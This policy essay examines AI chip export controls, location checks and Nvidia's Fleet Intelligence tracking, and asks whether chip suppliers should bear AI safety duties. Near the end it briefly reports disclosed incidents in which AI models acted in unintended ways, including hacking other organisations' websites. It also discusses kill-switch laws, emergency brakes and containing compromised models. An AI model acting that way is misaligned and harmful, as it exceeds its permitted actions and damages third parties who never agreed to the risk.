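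There is a sensible argument behind the sales talk. If the US government can't tell where chips go, its main way to stop smuggling through Malaysia is to restrict sales to everyone in Malaysia, as it did in November 2026. In a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), the bill's lead sponsors admitted that "no tool is foolproof" but said that new checks could open new markets. The Act would also ask Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but it wouldn't require Commerce to loosen any, so the extra sales depend on a later political decision.

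### How untested location checks are

SIA's phrase combines three claims, some better supported than others. Estimating distance by timing signals isn't new. Location checks on AI chips are fairly new, but engineers have demonstrated them on H100s, and Google may already be using something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Google's parent company tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security. But Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so its system doesn't have to cope with an owner who is trying to fool it.

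Calling built-in controls "untested" is therefore fair if it means they haven't been tested against smugglers or across millions of chips. Handling the alarms might be the hardest part. If 3 million exported chips checked in once a month and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, such as a network fault, suppliers would have 3,000 false alarms to explain every month. The June 2026 text gives them reasonable time to repair a faulty check before they would have to report it, which should remove most of these cases. Nobody will know how many remain until someone runs the system on a large number of chips.

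Some data centres also have no internet connection, for security reasons, so they can't answer pings. This was a serious problem for the May 2025 text, but it's a much weaker objection now that Commerce can accept inspections or written confirmations.

"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest part of the phrase, at least for a basic check that catches careless smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains that trade groups oppose using the technology and then cite its lack of use as evidence against it. A trial in one or two high-risk countries would remove that argument, and the Act's provision for regional differences would allow one.

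### Clipper, the Pentium III and the mining limiter

Suppliers have put controversial controls into chips before, and Nvidia's statement relies heavily on one example, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. An official with a court order could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

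Nvidia says that researchers found flaws in Clipper that malicious parties could have exploited, but the most famous flaw didn't make ordinary users less safe. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that the chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to confirm that a call carried the information the government needed to read it. A user could try random values until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts and usually less than an hour, and then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't read. The real danger to users was the stored keys, because anyone who stole both halves of a user's key could have decrypted that user's calls.

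Clipper also failed commercially. Companies didn't have to use it, free encryption programs without government access were available, and the US Justice Department was the only significant buyer of phones that contained it. The project had effectively ended by 1996. Clipper's history therefore supports nearly all of the suppliers' objections, but Clipper gave the government access to private conversations, whereas a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

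Intel's Pentium III is a closer comparison. In January 1999 Intel announced that each of these processors would contain a serial number that software could read, partly to make online shopping more secure and to help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days, fearing that websites would use the number to track people online. Intel agreed to switch the feature off by default, but a German computer magazine, *c't*, reported that software could turn it back on without the owner noticing. Intel left the number out of its next main processor, the Pentium 4.

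The controversy made the feature politically impossible but didn't visibly hurt the product. Intel's revenue rose by about 12% in 1999, to a record $29.4 billion. This doesn't prove that customers didn't care, because sales might have suffered if Intel hadn't backed down so fast. Those customers were mostly people buying home and office computers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have serial numbers and secret keys, but cloud companies use the keys as a selling point.

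Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining shows how a supplier behaves when a restriction suits its business. In 2021 Nvidia slowed mining on some of its graphics cards because it wanted to keep them available for gamers and sell miners a separate product. Before launching the RTX 3060, the company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that removed it, and later extended a new version of the limiter to several more cards. In August 2021 mining software brought the limited cards back to about 70% of their full mining performance, and by May 2022 other software had restored all of it.

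The limiter worked locally and Nvidia announced it openly, so it wasn't a kill switch. But it slowed down a product because of how its owner wanted to use it, which isn't far from the parking brake in Nvidia's comparison. Gamers mostly welcomed it, and the cards sold out anyway because graphics cards were scarce. AI chips are scarce now, so buyers would probably accept considerable restrictions. The limiter also shows that a control may not last long when a chip's owners have physical access to it and a reason to break the control. Miners defeated the limiter in little more than a year, and a smuggler with thousands of $35,000 chips has much more money at stake.

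### How Fleet Intelligence works

Of Nvidia's available products, Fleet Intelligence comes closest to a location control. The company announced it in December 2025 to help customers manage large numbers of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that maps a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity.

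The customer installs the software on its own servers, where it collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to the service. The GPUs can sign statements that identify them, and signal delays indicate roughly where they are. Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors that they still have their chips. The software can't switch a GPU off.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, and promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then. Even if they were all GB300s, they would have the processing performance of only about 250,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated was operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

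The new requirement will raise that figure, and it targets the right kind of customer, since Megaspeed was a neocloud based outside the United States. It still leaves large gaps:

- Hyperscalers, American neoclouds and companies that buy chips for their own use don't have to install it.
- A shell company that imports servers and ships them straight to China will never switch the software on.
- Its attestation feature doesn't support the H100 or H200, which are the chips in many existing data centres.
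- It can show that a chip is in Johor, but not that the person using it is in Beijing.
- It doesn't cover chips from AMD, Google or Huawei.

An owner can also stop running the software. Nvidia would then see that the chips had stopped reporting, and it could refuse to sell that customer any more. In a shortage, this is a serious threat to a neocloud that wants to grow. Nvidia didn't say in its announcement whether it would cut off such customers, how long a chip could go without reporting, or whether it would tell BIS. Those decisions will matter more than the software, because tracking does little good if nobody acts on a warning.

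Customers seem willing to accept tracking so far. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help to get GPUs approved there, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is only one seller, and he spoke just after the US had restricted shipments to Malaysia, but his answer suggests that tracking can be commercially feasible when the alternative is having no chips.

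### What moved Nvidia

Nvidia's November 2026 announcement followed a change in the pressure on the company, not an engineering breakthrough. The software had been available for almost a year, and Nvidia could legally have made it a condition of sale at any time. In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that the announcement came the day before Jensen Huang faced Congress, and cites Bloomberg's description of it as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

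The hearings can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia had begun to tighten its rules earlier. On 6 November, several days before Huang resigned, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. But Washington was already frustrated about smuggling through Southeast Asia, so this step was probably a response to political pressure too.

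Nvidia also had commercial reasons to require Fleet Intelligence. Its shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had stopped, and a tracking system might persuade BIS to grant licences sooner. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce will have to decide which mechanisms meet its requirements. A supplier with a working system on 100,000 GPUs will be well placed to argue that its own system qualifies, and AMD would then have to catch up. Nvidia may also care about smuggling, but it already had reason to when Megaspeed resisted questions about its chips, and it didn't require Fleet Intelligence then.

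Nvidia's choice not to require the software probably made a difference. If it had required the software from December 2025, many of the chips it sold to foreign neoclouds over the following year would already be reporting their location. Most customers would probably have agreed, because they were competing for chips and had few alternatives. For that year, Nvidia decided whether the control would exist, and no technical or commercial obstacle forced it to wait.

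Because the requirement is a condition of sale, Nvidia could drop it or grant exceptions once Congress loses interest. It would have good reason to do so if chips became plentiful and customers started to complain. The Chip Security Act would move the decision to the Commerce Department, which might choose pings, accept written confirmations or waive the requirement. Nvidia would still have a lot of influence, because Commerce can't write the firmware.

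## What suppliers have promised on AI safety and what the law asks of them

Besides tracking where chips are through Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia has made public promises about the safety of AI itself, but these apply to the models it builds, which are a small part of its business. A supplier could have two kinds of safety duty. As a developer, it might have to test its own models and keep their weights secure. As a seller of hardware, it might have to report large orders, find out what a customer plans to train, or turn away a reckless customer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google both develop models and rent out computing. Nvidia similarly sells chips and publishes its own models, called Nemotron, which anyone can download.

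Researchers have acknowledged the suppliers' part in AI safety, but it is less clear whether lawmakers and the suppliers themselves have. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments could use compute to see who was developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards safer uses and to enforce rules. Much of the later research on cloud companies and built-in controls draws on these ideas.

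### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia joined in February 2025, along with the AI developers Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025). No other company had joined by December 2025, so the commitments did not cover TSMC, SK hynix, AMD, ASML or CoreWeave.

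The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models and to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But the text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies to "frontier AI models or systems only". Samsung's commitment therefore covers any frontier model it trains but places no conditions on the memory it sells. Nvidia could keep its promise and still sell 100,000 chips to a developer that had made no such promise.

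Each of the original signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published one. These included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but not Samsung. Samsung faces no penalty because the commitments are voluntary.

G42 has published an AI safety framework. The US government's public conditions for G42's chips don't cover dangerous capabilities, so any promise G42 made to test for them is voluntary, and G42 could withdraw it.

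### Nvidia's and the hyperscalers' frameworks

Nvidia's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applies from August 2025. It states that the company isn't developing any frontier models, and defines a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul definition also includes models that match the most advanced ones. Under Nvidia's definition, a company that always matched the leading models but never surpassed them would have no frontier models.

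Nvidia's staff first score a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three scores counts. A frontier model gets a 5, which means that an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, has to approve a detailed assessment. Staff then score each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

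Each of the three factors can be at most 4, so the highest possible score is 64. In the framework's example, disinformation starts at 49 and falls to 5 once engineers add prompt filters, limits on use and watermarks. (The scoring table can't actually produce 49. The nearest possible score is 48, so nobody seems to have worked the example through.)

Simkin and colleagues list four hazards that frontier models may pose: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They don't list loss of human control over a model, which Google DeepMind's framework does address.

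Nvidia's framework covers "AI-based products", which are mainly model files, software packages that contain models, online access to models, and systems built into machines such as robots and vehicles. It doesn't list chips, which bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. Simkin and colleagues consider their three criteria a better guide to risk than compute thresholds. That view is reasonable, and Kaplan's figures on Claude give it some support, but it is also convenient for a chip company because a compute threshold gives regulators a reason to count chips.

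The hyperscalers' frameworks focus more than Nvidia's on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they too cover only the companies' own models. This leaves a larger gap than it does for Nvidia because the hyperscalers' customers train models in the hyperscalers' data centers. Amazon, for example, could hold its own models to a strict standard while renting computing power to a developer that has none.

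### What AI safety law covers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Nvidia wasn't on the first list of signatories that August.

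Nvidia may nonetheless have duties under the Act as a developer. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 model, which has 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens:

6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly twice the EU threshold. Nvidia released this model in 2024, before the rules applied, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The Act puts no comparable duty on Nvidia when it sells the tens of thousands of chips that someone else uses to train a larger model.

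California's SB 53 also regulates developers. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a committee of the state legislature, the law's main duties fall on developers that use a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Nvidia's revenue is well above that threshold, but selling chips doesn't make it a developer. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach.

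Congress considered several federal bills in 2026. Drafters of the Great American AI Act, a proposal from June, included language that could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The newer bills would leave stronger state laws alone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

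- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model.
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent auditors and set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version covered developers according to their computing, revenue and spending, as Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains.

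None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe falls on a company for selling or renting out chips. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, make companies limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input, so the government could cap how much a lab used. Only the lab would have to obey the cap, so its supplier could go on delivering chips. Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect.

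A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The firms would have to build the technical means to carry out such orders. The models will often be running on machines owned by a cloud company.

### Earlier attempts to reach suppliers

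American lawmakers and officials have tried to give suppliers safety duties before. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the government. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

California's SB 1047, the much broader bill that preceded SB 53, used the same threshold. It would have required cluster operators to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, ask whether they meant to train one, and be able to promptly shut down the machines those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because he objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. His objection had little to do with the requirements for cluster operators.

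That December, five senators introduced a bill in the US Congress, S. 5616, that would have created an AI safety review office. One section covered oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended, shortly before Trump revoked Biden's order.

| Instrument | Who has duties | Does it reach sellers or renters of chips? |
|---|---|---|
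| Seoul commitments | Signatories, for their own frontier models | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Frontier developers | Not directly |
| Biden's 2023 order | Developers and owners of large clusters | Yes, until January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Developers and cluster operators | Yes, but vetoed |
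| S. 5616 | Frontier models, chips and rented computing | Yes, but expired |

All three measures that covered suppliers failed within four months. Lawmakers already had draft language for supplier duties, but they appear to have left it out of the newer bills, possibly because a narrower bill is easier to pass.

### What suppliers' leaders say about AI risk

Jensen Huang's frequent remarks on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 were fairly consistent about unsafe products but less so about how worried anyone should be. In August he suggested that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He then called the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings irresponsible, while supporting outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).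 He also said "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, but dismissed the frontier labs' fears as a "distraction" (Roach, 24 September 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*).

Huang argued at a meeting held by King Charles on 17 September that governments should regulate products built on AI and leave the underlying technology alone. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he compared AI to an aircraft engine that needs proper testing before release. Under this approach, the duties would fall on Nvidia's customers. It would also do little about models that a lab uses internally and never releases. Under the SAFE AI Act, those models would be tested too.

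The most important of these statements came in October, when Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. He replied, "It's a hypothetical, but yes" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026)). He added that Nvidia would talk to the company first, that its technology is "general-purpose", and that there was "a limit to the judgment we apply" to how customers use it. He thereby acknowledged that a chip seller can affect safety, but he gave no standard for deciding who is unsafe. He also treated a cut-off as hypothetical even though OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed several incidents in which their models behaved in unintended ways, including hacking other organisations' websites (Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026)).

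Nvidia also promised $250 million worth of computing time over five years for British research on AI safety. At $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 2,850 chips running for the full five years, which is a lot for university researchers. The promise doesn't require Nvidia to change how it sells chips.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has sounded more worried. In October 2026 he wrote that companies "must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start", and called for an emergency brake that could stop a model in the middle of a task. He was addressing companies that use AI, but Microsoft could build such a brake into its own cloud, where it would also protect customers who hadn't installed one.

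Huang and Nvidia also favour open models, whose weights anyone can download. In his December statement to the Senate, Huang argued that these models help researchers examine AI and make it safer. That is true, but Nvidia concedes in its own framework that a developer has fewer ways to reduce the risks of a downloadable model. Open models also help Nvidia's business, since every company that runs one needs chips.

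### A security matter before a safety matter

In the same statement, Huang admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He then immediately discussed the methods that China and others might use to obtain restricted technology. The remedies he listed were also about security, including a more senior role for the chief security officer. The statement uses "national security" five times and "safety" once, in the passage on open models. The hearing was about export controls, so this emphasis is only weak evidence of what Huang cares about, but it reflects what Congress had asked him to explain.

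The senators made the same distinction. Tim Scott asked whether companies could handle America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren said she wanted to rein in AI development, but argued that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", no American wants the Chinese military to use American AI. Even the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group, endorsed the Chip Security Act as a way to close a gap in national security, citing Chinese missile simulations and surveillance. It may have chosen this argument because it was the most likely to persuade Congress.

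Security and safety overlap, since both include keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile governments. They diverge for customers in friendly countries, because export restrictions do not depend on how careful a developer is. In that sense, Congress treats suppliers as a security matter and, for now, hardly at all as a safety matter.

### Whether suppliers should have safety duties

The best reason to give suppliers safety duties is enforcement. If the commerce secretary orders a developer to halt a model, and the developer refuses or has lost control of it, the cloud company can still stop the machines. A legal duty to act on such an order would give the government a second way to enforce it. The three bills would also put their new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already licenses chip exports. The department could then compare the computing power a developer declared with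 what suppliers had sold or rented to it.

Huang objects that chips are general-purpose. The same H200 can forecast the weather or train a chatbot, and Nvidia can't know what every small buyer will do with one. This is a good reason to exempt small orders, but it's much less convincing for an AI lab that wants 30,000 chips. Nvidia already vets the companies whose data centres it helps to finance, so it is willing to judge customers when its own money is at risk.

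Others would say that duties belong with developers, who know their models and can test them. This seems right for testing, since a chip seller would be a poor judge of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and sharing the responsibility might make the developer less accountable. But suppliers can count chips and carry out shutdown orders better than anyone else. Counting will become less useful, though, as developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability.

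The most serious objection to safety duties is that they could give a few companies more power. If Nvidia could refuse chips to any lab it considered unsafe, it could cite safety as an excuse to refuse a customer that was designing rival chips. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in which labs do well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could cut off labs that compete with their own models. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls on compute could concentrate power. A law could reduce this risk by letting a regulator decide which labs are unsafe and requiring suppliers only to report large clusters and carry out lawful orders. Huang's offer to cut off an unsafe customer would let Nvidia decide, with no published standard that the customer could appeal to.
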